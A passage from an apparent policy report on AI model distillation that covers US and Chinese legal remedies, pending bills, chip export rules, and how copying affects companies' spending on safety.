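Using a stolen password is different, since the password is the barrier. False accounts fall somewhere between the two. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington concluded that researchers would not violate the Act by opening fake accounts on job websites that let anybody sign up. Anthropic excludes Chinese companies, bans accounts and sometimes checks identities, so a distiller who lies to get past those checks is closer to someone evading a barrier. In another California case, Facebook won against a company that kept collecting its users' data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. A developer that returns under new names after a ban seems to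 be in a similar position. Judge Stearns's decision to let the computer-fraud claim against Doximity proceed also suggests that posing as a doctor on a service meant for doctors may be enough to violate the Act.

Under ordinary fraud law, paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the purchase, and so is using another person's identity to commit fraud. It is less clear whether a distiller who uses a false name but pays full price commits fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a defendant can commit wire fraud without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss. Prosecutors must still show that the lie was important to the deal and that the defendant meant to obtain money or property, so a court would have to decide whether a model's answers, or the computing time that produced them, are the provider's property.

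These laws fit the access view well because they punish the lie or the theft and don't address the training. This also limits their value to providers, since the student model would stay on sale even if the account operator went to prison for card fraud.

### Unfair competition in America and China

American states have laws against unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to displace most such claims about copying. The unjust-enrichment claim against Doximity has survived so far. Providers have also considered old property law, under which interfering with someone's equipment can be unlawful. In California, such a claim requires damage to the equipment itself. A court let X pursue one after the company alleged that scraping had caused server failures, but a distiller does no such damage if the provider's servers handle its requests normally.

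Chinese law protects models more than one might expect. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, trained a model to turn users' photos and videos into animated characters, using commissioned drawings paired with matching real-life images. A company called Yiruike later added a similar effect to its B612 app. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court compared the two models and found their architecture and the data in their layers nearly identical. Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences.

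In March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule about honest business conduct. It did not treat the model as a copyrighted work. Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it, and Yiruike had used the architecture and parameters without permission. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes this as the first Chinese ruling to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way.

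The ruling clearly helps against someone who reuses weights. It doesn't directly cover distillation, because a student model has its own parameters, which a court would probably find quite different from the teacher's. But Article 2 is flexible, and Chinese courts have used unfair-competition law against people who harvest data. IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advisory service, describes a case in which a court held that an online shopping platform had rights over the data it had lawfully collected and processed. The defendant had raised the platform's costs and diverted its traffic. A revision of the law that took effect in October 2025 also prohibits using fraud or evading technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds.

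Chinese law as written may cover large-scale distillation through false accounts more directly than American copyright or trade secret law does. An American provider would still have to persuade a Chinese court that its model's answers count as data it holds, and that it deserves protection in a market it refuses to serve.

### A million transcripts from a reseller

Suppose a reseller opens accounts with an American provider under false names and pays with stolen cards. It sells cheap access to programmers and secretly saves their conversations. A foreign laboratory then buys a million of these transcripts and trains a model on them. The laboratory has never opened an account with the provider or accepted its terms. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought conversations from vendors of this kind.

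The provider has no copyright claim, because it doesn't own the answers. The programmers might own their longer and more original prompts, so they could have a copyright claim against the laboratory. The provider can sue the reseller for breach of contract but not the laboratory, which made no promise. It could argue that the laboratory induced the reseller to break the contract, but this would be hard to prove if the reseller collected the transcripts before finding a buyer, and copyright law might displace the claim.

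Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a buyer who acquires a trade secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. A suspiciously low price might help to show this. But ordinary answers to programming questions aren't secret, so a claim would have to involve transcripts that contained hidden reasoning. The Act covers conduct abroad only if the offender is American or some act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. The reseller's deception of an American provider might satisfy the second condition.

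The reseller has committed card fraud and perhaps violated the hacking law. The laboratory did not access the provider's computers, and if it only bought what the reseller offered, it is probably not guilty of either offence. In China the provider could argue that the laboratory used data obtained by fraud, but the provider would be asking a court to extend the law to a buyer who deceived nobody.

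A laboratory that ordered the transcripts faces more legal risk than one that only bought them. If it gave the reseller a list of prompts and knew how the accounts were obtained, prosecutors could treat it as a conspirator in the fraud, and the provider could treat the reseller as the laboratory's agent. The transcripts and the trained model might be identical in both cases, so the provider would need messages or payment records that link the two companies. A watermark in the student model would not establish that link. Even with such evidence, the provider would have to enforce any judgment against a company whose staff and money are probably abroad.

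| Doctrine | Does it reach stolen weights? | Does it reach harvested outputs? | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US copyright | Doubtful | Almost never | Neither has an obvious human author |
| US trade secret law | Yes, if the owner kept them secret | Rarely; hidden reasoning is the best candidate | The provider sells the answers to any customer |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Yes, if the owner kept them secret | Rarely | Testing a publicly available product is lawful |
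| Contract | Yes, against an employee or partner who promised to protect them | Yes, against a customer who accepted the terms | Pre-emption, and no claim against third parties |
| US hacking law | Yes, if the thief broke in | With stolen passwords, yes; with false accounts, perhaps | Breaking a provider's terms is not hacking |
| US fraud law | Only if the thief used deception | Yes, where the distiller used stolen cards; less clearly for a false name | It punishes the deception and leaves the student model alone |
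| US unfair-competition law | Perhaps | Doubtful | Copyright law displaces many of the claims |
| Chinese unfair-competition law | Yes, after the Douyin ruling | Perhaps, if the distiller used fraud | No known ruling on distillation |

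## New government measures against distillation

By early December 2026 the US government had accused Chinese developers of distillation in a White House memorandum, a joint security advisory and talks with Chinese regulators. It doesn't appear to have punished any of them for distillation, and the bills that would encourage or require punishment were apparently still before Congress. The measure most likely to slow these developers is a restriction on the chips they can rent, which took effect on 19 November and doesn't limit their collection of answers from models.

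Foreign developers are hard to punish because their staff and assets are mostly outside the United States and the companies accusing them hold most of the evidence. A measure that overcame both problems could still do more harm than good if it burdened the many customers and cloud companies that have nothing to do with distillation.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum describes industrial-scale campaigns in which foreign entities, mainly in China, use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking to extract capabilities from American frontier models. Kratsios acknowledged that the resulting models do not fully replicate the originals, but warned that they perform comparably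 on some benchmarks at lower cost.

This description depends on concealment as well as scale. A foreign company that openly bought a million answers would not obviously fit it, even if training on them broke the provider's terms.

The memorandum commits the government to four things:

1. Telling American AI companies what it knows about the distillers and their tactics.
2. Helping the companies coordinate their defences.
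3. Developing best practices with them for detecting and stopping distillation.
4. Exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

The first three measures place little burden on lawful users and don't require proof that anyone has done wrong. They may also help with detection, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Chan, quoted in an AP report by O'Brien (2026), *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, thought the government could make a real difference by getting AI companies to work together.

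Only the fourth commitment could lead to punishment, and it is the vaguest. IAPS complained that the memorandum gave no detail on how the government would hold distillers accountable and no enforcement plan. The memorandum also did not mention chips, although distillers need them to train models on the answers they collect, and Chinese developers can rent American chips in other countries.

### What the House bill would do

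On 15 April 2026, U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0, after moving responsibility for it from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*, a plain-language summary, says the bill targets "model extraction attacks", in which someone queries a closed-source model to replicate it or train a competitor while dodging the owner's access controls. Despite the name, this covers ordinary distillation and not just the recovery of a model's weights. The process would run as follows:

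1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department identifies the foreign companies behind such attacks and the operators of the fraudulent account networks they use. It also examines their methods and any help they had from governments.
2. Within another 30 days it reports to Congress. The companies' names go on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the department updates its assessment every year for three years.
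3. A committee of officials from several agencies votes on whether to add each company, and certain majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List.
4. The president may also freeze a company's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law known as IEEPA.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that this would cost $35 million up to 2031.

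The assessment may be the most useful part. Just Security expects it to produce findings on how much each developer relies on distillation, which nobody has yet established in public. But sharing records would be voluntary for American companies, and Chinese developers would have no reason to share theirs. Unless intelligence agencies know much more than they have published, officials could only be summarising the accusers' evidence.

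The process is also slow compared with AI development. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so it could distil a model and release the result before the company appeared on the list.

### Who could end up on the list

The bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, defines "entity of concern" broadly. The term covers any company abroad that attempts an extraction attack. It also covers all companies based in a "country of concern" and the companies they control, whatever they have done. This breadth does little harm in the bill as it stands, because the penalties apply only to companies that officials link to an attack. But one of IAPS's proposed amendments would bar federal agencies from using "any AI model developed by an entity of concern". Read literally, that would bar agencies from using any Chinese model, including those of developers that nobody has accused of distillation.

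Critics focus on the definition of an attack. The Taiwanese news report 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes experts' concern that the definition relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. Microsoft's terms, for example, forbid more kinds of training than OpenAI's, so the same project could count as an attack on one company's model but not on the other's.

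The suggested remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which is close to the access view. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the bill "a strong starting point" but also wants changes to protect legitimate research.

A definition based on querying a model can also be too narrow. A developer that buys other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, may never have queried the model, so the bill might apply to the sellers but not to the developer that profited.

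The bill's critics also want officials to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Attribution can be wrong, and Anthropic reported that accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Officials can base Entity List and IEEPA decisions on classified material. Just Security notes that this makes the decisions hard to overturn in court but also hard for outsiders to check.

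### How much the penalties would hurt

A company on the Entity List needs a licence to receive goods and technology covered by American export rules. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

A listing would add less to the restrictions on a Chinese AI developer than it seems to. Nvidia's H100 chips have needed a licence for shipment to China since 2022, so the developer already struggles to import the goods it wants most. A listing would have more effect on its foreign affiliates and its other American purchases. It would not remove the answers the developer has collected or stop it from selling a model trained on them.

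IEEPA sanctions would be much more severe. They would freeze any property the company had under American jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with it. They would also do more damage to bystanders, because American cloud providers and model platforms would have to make sure no customer or supplier was a blocked company. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under a commercial arrangement. If the president blocked Moonshot, Cursor would probably have to stop paying it, and would need legal advice on whether it could keep using weights it had already downloaded.

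The damage from sanctions would depend on the target. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign, trades with far more American companies than Moonshot does, so it may be the hardest alleged distiller to sanction.

### The Senate bill and the end of the Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, is similar. Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 August with two other senators. One of them, Tim Scott, chairs the Banking Committee, which must consider the bill first.

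The two bills may differ in how much choice they leave to the president. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, reads the BLADE Act as requiring officials to list and sanction the companies they identify, unless the president certifies that a waiver is in the national interest. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, says only that the bill would "authorize" these penalties.

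Just Security defends the optional sanctions in the House bill, arguing that a president who can postpone sanctions, or offer not to impose them, has something to bargain with. That is true only if the other side believes the president might impose them. The government's record in 2026 makes that hard to believe, which is an argument for mandatory penalties with a waiver. The president could still bargain, but would have to explain in writing why a company was not penalized.

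Neither bill appears to have become law. In June, Huizenga submitted an amendment containing his bill's definitions to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283.

Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. But The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) identified three China bills in the Senate's version in November, all about chips and chipmaking equipment. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

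A milder bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards institute, help AI companies counter distillation, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. A House China Committee report recommended that officials treat model extraction as industrial espionage and refer cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

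### Warnings without penalties

The administration can add companies to the Entity List or use IEEPA without a new law, as Just Security points out, but so far it has mostly issued warnings.

On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Chan doubted at the time that Trump would want a confrontation before his planned visit to Beijing in May.

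By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Whatever the grounds for listing DeepSeek, officials had the legal power to do so and enough evidence to satisfy the panel. H.R. 8283 would still let the same officials hold off for diplomatic reasons.

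In July American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu but got no concrete commitments. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to IP theft. He did not say what distillation would qualify. If he meant theft under existing law, his warning would cover few campaigns, because copyright and trade secret law rarely protect a model's ordinary answers.

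In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory, but penalised none of them. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November, the government added the company Megaspeed to the list, but over the suspected diversion of chips to China.

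Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and distillation was one source of friction between them. The Commerce Department announced a new chip rule two days before the summit, and it took effect on the summit's last day. The department published guidance on the rule on 1 December, so it had not dropped the rule after the summit.

### Limits on rented chips

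Export controls stop Chinese developers from importing the best American chips, but until November they could rent the same chips in other countries. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways they have made up for their shortage of computing power.

The new rule requires operators of data centres outside the United States to get a licence before they provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the government has finished considering public comments. The Business Times puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's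 more advanced chips. The two figures agree if each of those chips has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s.

Operators that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and officials will review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

A rough calculation shows what a developer could still do with 750 H100s. Training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 750 of them manage 3 × 10¹⁷, so

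training time in seconds = 6ND / (3 × 10¹⁷).

At 2,000 tokens per answer, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain about 302 billion tokens. A model that uses 32 billion weights per token could be fine-tuned on all of them in about 2.2 days, whereas pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 111 days. Pre-training a flagship model with five times as many weights per token on twice as much text would take about three years.

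The rule therefore leaves developers with plenty of computing power to fine-tune on another model's answers, but not enough to pre-train a flagship abroad without a licence. Chan told VOA that he expects defences against distillation to have an effect sooner, because they interfere with the fine-tuning behind intermediate releases. He expects limits on rented chips to have a major effect on the pre-training of flagships.

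Moonshot seems especially exposed. It rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. If it loses access to them entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It has since tried harder to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Z.ai and DeepSeek may cope better because they have been adapting their work to Huawei's chips.

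Unlike sanctions, the rule does not require officials to prove distillation, which is a big practical advantage. They only need to know who is renting the chips and how many. The disadvantage is that the rule treats all Chinese companies alike, including those that have never distilled an American model.

The rule will also work only as well as the checks on customers. Data centres and chip exporters must find out whether Chinese state-owned enterprises or entities in Macau own or control a customer, even indirectly. A developer might try to get around the rule by renting through a shell company, or by renting 700 chips from each of several operators. VOA does not list companies that sell access to models through an API among those that must make these checks, so the rule does not make OpenAI or Anthropic verify who is querying their models.

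The rule is already burdening lawful buyers. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers may now have to wait for a licence that a qualifying American competitor in Malaysia does not need.

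### The abandoned control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights directly. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for trusted companies and countries. At the rate used above, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for that much computing. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

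The framework also limited chip exports to countries around the world, partly because of concerns about smuggling to China, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Γερουσία θέλει να «μαζέψει» τον έλεγχο του Τραμπ*. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

An export control on model weights regulates companies that move weights openly, for instance to a data centre abroad. A thief would not apply for a licence, although prosecutors could charge the thief with an export violation as well as theft. The control would not cover distillation, because the teacher model's weights never leave its owner's servers.

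A newer proposal focuses on finding out about thefts. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that would require the Defense Department's largest AI suppliers to report how they protect their weights. They would also have to report within 72 hours anything that posed an acute risk to national security.

### Sharing information between rivals

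A distiller banned by one AI company can move to another, so the companies have a reason to share warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began warning each other in 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to exchange.

According to Just Security, antitrust law would probably allow companies to share narrow kinds of information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network. But courts judge such cases individually, and cautious company lawyers would rather avoid a test case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission removed a similar doubt about cybersecurity in 2014 by stating that antitrust law should not block legitimate information sharing. Congress put that position into law the following year.

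*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), a bill introduced on 23 July, would give AI companies a defence if someone sued them for cooperating against distillation or other serious security risks. A company would have to prove that it qualified for this defence, and would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal.

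The bill seems designed for companies to share evidence but decide separately whom to ban. For example, Anthropic might find 500 fraudulent accounts that share payment details and send those details to OpenAI and Google, which would each check their own records and make their own decisions. If all three instead agreed never to serve a particular reseller, they would come much closer to a boycott. Separate decisions are also safer for honest customers, because one company's mistake would not automatically shut them out of every leading model.

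| Measure | Reach over foreign developers | What officials must establish | Burden on lawful users and cloud companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSTM-4 | None directly | Nothing, since it imposes no penalty | Very light |
| Public list of attackers | Damages reputations, but restricts nothing by itself | That a company carried out an attack or ran a fraudulent account network | Light, unless customers avoid every Chinese model |
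| Entity List | Limits purchases covered by American export rules | Enough to win a committee vote | Moderate; suppliers must screen customers |
| IEEPA sanctions | Strong where the company needs American money or partners | Enough for a presidential decision, possibly from classified material | Heavy |
| November computing rule | Strong for developers that rent chips abroad | Who controls the customer and how much it rents | Heavy for data centres in the five added countries |
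| Export control on weights (abandoned) | Weak against thieves; none over distillers | That weights left without a licence | Moderate for companies with data centres abroad |
| Information sharing | Indirect, by making new accounts harder to open | Nothing; companies use their own records | Light, if each company makes its own decisions |

### What China and American allies have done

Chinese regulators could reach Chinese developers more easily than any American agency can. They could inspect a company's training records and order it to stop using false accounts. At Chengdu, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to IP theft. The Straits Times reports that developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. A clear answer would help honest developers in both countries.

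Beijing has little incentive to give a strict one. Its industrial policy encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, and its foreign ministry treats American complaints as attempts to hold China back. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the November rule violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures" in response.

American pressure could also speed up Chinese developers' independence, which it is meant to prevent. Fudan University expects restrictions on distillation to leave Chinese developers short of good synthetic data at first, but to push them towards more fundamental innovation later. Chan makes a similar prediction about chips. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he also expects the move to domestic hardware to make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

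Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have adopted a measure aimed at distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have jointly tested Kimi K3, but they measured what the model could do, not how Moonshot trained it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to protect the most capable general-purpose models against cyberattacks. This should make weights harder to steal, but it does not stop anyone from training on a model's answers.

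## What copying and its regulation do to spending on safety

In its March memo, IAPS warned that distillation could weaken the commercial incentives to invest in frontier AI. Copying might also reduce spending on safety, because the same revenue and investment pay for safety work. Rules against copying could protect that money, but they would not require anyone to spend it on safety. Some measures against copying also obstruct the outside researchers who check whether models are safe.

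### Why copying could discourage investment

Appropriability is how much of an investment's benefit the investor can keep. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies would do too little research, because knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce, so others get much of the benefit. Governments grant patents partly to solve this problem. But Levin and colleagues reported in 1987 that American research managers generally rated lead time, the period before rivals can offer something similar, as better protection for new products than patents. Lead time should matter even more to AI companies, because the law gives them little protection against distillation.

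The magazine Palladium estimates that research and training can account for over half of a major AI company's computing costs, with the rest spent on serving customers. If the share were half, a company that served somebody else's open-weight model could charge half as much and still cover its computing costs. It would have this advantage whether or not the model's developer had distilled it from another model.

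Yet companies do invest in models they then give away. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore expect longer-term gains, so a short-term loss of revenue doesn't always stop investment.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, offer what they believe is the first economic model of distillation. A competitor buys answers from an established company and trains a cheaper, somewhat worse model on them. Each customer then chooses the model with the highest value of

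s × q − p,

where q is the model's quality, p is its price and s is how much that customer cares about quality. A customer who would get less than zero from both models buys neither.

In one of their illustrations, the original has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.6, the copy has a quality of 0.5 and a price of 0.15, and customers' values of s are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without the copy, 40 customers in every 100 buy the original, which earns 24. With the copy available, only the ten customers with s above 0.9 still buy the original, so its earnings fall to 6 (plus whatever the competitor pays for answers). Another 60 buy the copy. The total value customers get beyond the price they pay rises from 8 to 12.5.

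The original's owner can compete by selling a small model of its own. If that model matches the copy's quality at a slightly lower price, the owner wins those 60 customers. At the retraining cost assumed in the illustration, the owner's earnings recover to about 14, still well below 24.

Sen and colleagues hold the original's quality fixed, so their model can't show whether the company would have built the original if it had known it would be copied. The model also doesn't include safety, unless customers count safety as part of quality.

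### When safety work pays for itself

Suppose a model costs $100 million to build and brings in $10 million a month for 18 months. Its owner receives $180 million in revenue and gains $80 million. If a copy appears after month 8 and cuts revenue to $4 million a month, total revenue falls to $120 million and the gain to $20 million. Safety work costing $25 million would then leave the owner with a loss of $5 million.

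If some buyers insist on safeguards that the copy lacks, and their purchases restore half of the $60 million in lost revenue, the owner gains $25 million after paying for the safety work.

| Situation (figures in $ million) | Gain without safety work | Gain with safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No copy, and nobody rewards safety | 80 | 55 |
| Copy after month 8, and nobody rewards safety | 20 | −5 |
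| Copy after month 8, and buyers who want safeguards restore half the loss | 20 | 25 |

If nobody rewards safety, the safety work reduces the owner's profit by $25 million with or without a copy, so an owner who cares only about profit would skip it either way. Copying matters more to an owner who wants to do the safety work anyway, because it determines whether that owner can do it without losing money.

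A copy without safeguards could even make safety more profitable, because the original would offer something its cheap rival lacks. In this example, the safety work pays for itself if it wins back more than about 42 percent of the lost revenue (25/60). Nobody appears to have measured how much revenue safeguards bring in for a real AI company, so we can't tell which row of the table is most realistic.

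A regulator could also reward safety work by making it a condition of sale. If the condition applied only to the original model, its owner would still lose $5 million and might not build the model. Suppose the condition also applied to the copier, and meeting it delayed the copy by four months. The original would earn an extra $6 million in each of those months, turning its owner's $5 million loss into a $19 million gain. That is almost as much as the owner would have gained by skipping the safety work if there were no such rule.

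Companies cannot capture all the benefits of their safety research, and rules against distillation would not solve this problem. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exploratory safety research has high upfront costs and its results spread easily to other companies, so the market probably supplies too little of it. Economic models of AI often have to allow for such spillovers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation might affect the economy, does so with an optional setting that makes research less productive. For safety research, the usual remedy would be public grants, because society gains when a company's rivals copy its safety methods.

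### Promises that depend on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly links a company's safety promises to its lead over competitors. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with promises that depend on what competitors do.

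Two of them could require a delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 roughly defines as able to achieve in one year what took two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace.

1. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has "a significant lead".
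2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a similar argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A copier could release Anthropic from both promises. If a rival distilled Claude and was about to build a highly capable model with poor safeguards, Anthropic would no longer have evidence that its competitors were far behind, or that they were all careful. A distilled model well short of the threshold would not affect either promise, however many customers it took.

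Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the change from inside the company, adds that Anthropic had always said it might drop key promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. Those promises were therefore tied to competitors' behavior before the 2026 policy, although the old wording made this easier to miss.

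Losing the lead would end an obligation to pause, but Anthropic could still choose to pause. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company clarified in April that it may consider pausing even when neither promise applies.

This is one company's policy, and the company also asks governments to restrict its rivals, so it benefits if people believe its lead makes the world safer. The critic Nathan Calvin lists among his complaints Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who named several decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology requests aggressively and refusing Chinese customers. Some of these decisions also protect Anthropic's lead, so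 they don't show what it would do without one.

### Models of a race

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of why a small lead in AI development might be dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a race between several teams to build transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

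If a team wins without a disaster, it gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e measures how much they mind losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It will therefore leave the leader alone as long as

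s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, and still win. If the lead Δ is 0.4 and e is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If copying halves the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

The example assumes that the second team could win on its own. A copier that depends on the leader's answers is in a weaker position, because it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. It might catch up during a long pause, but it would then have to stop or do its own research. The leader could therefore pause for longer without being overtaken if its closest rival were a pure copier rather than an equally close independent developer.

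mtslive, in *America First*, makes a related argument, that slowing American developers would probably also slow open models elsewhere. The writer calls this speculation. A short pause might not slow a copier at all, since a developer several months behind still has the leader's existing models to distil.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, and can pause, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. In one equilibrium, both race. In another, the leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The trailing company never pauses. When the risk of disaster is moderate, both equilibria are possible, and racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

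This model doesn't include copying, but the leader's pause would be shorter if rivals caught up faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes what appears to be the same model to Fudenberg and Koh, and notes that pausing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. Covert distillation could worsen this problem by making it harder for a leader to tell how close its rival is.

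### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but Amodei gave a date for the start of training.

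Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay is about 12 to 23 percent of it. This fits the idea that a lead gives a company time for safety work. But he also said leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic evidently didn't need a long lead over every rival to delay.

The threat of copying was one reason for some of the spending. Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights and underlying technology harder to steal, and it plans to move more research into similar environments. These protect the public from thieves who would use the weights to cause harm, as well as protecting Anthropic's commercial secrets. Copying can therefore raise spending on security even if it lowers the revenue available for other kinds of safety work.

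Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares were up 8 percent, though the report doesn't show that the delay caused the rise. Critics already doubted the company's caution. In mid-November the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised it for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

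A single delay can't show how copying affects safety spending. Anthropic still moved staff to safety only two months after accusing Alibaba of distilling Claude. Without the alleged copying, it might have moved more staff, or fewer if it had felt less threatened.

### Protection without safety

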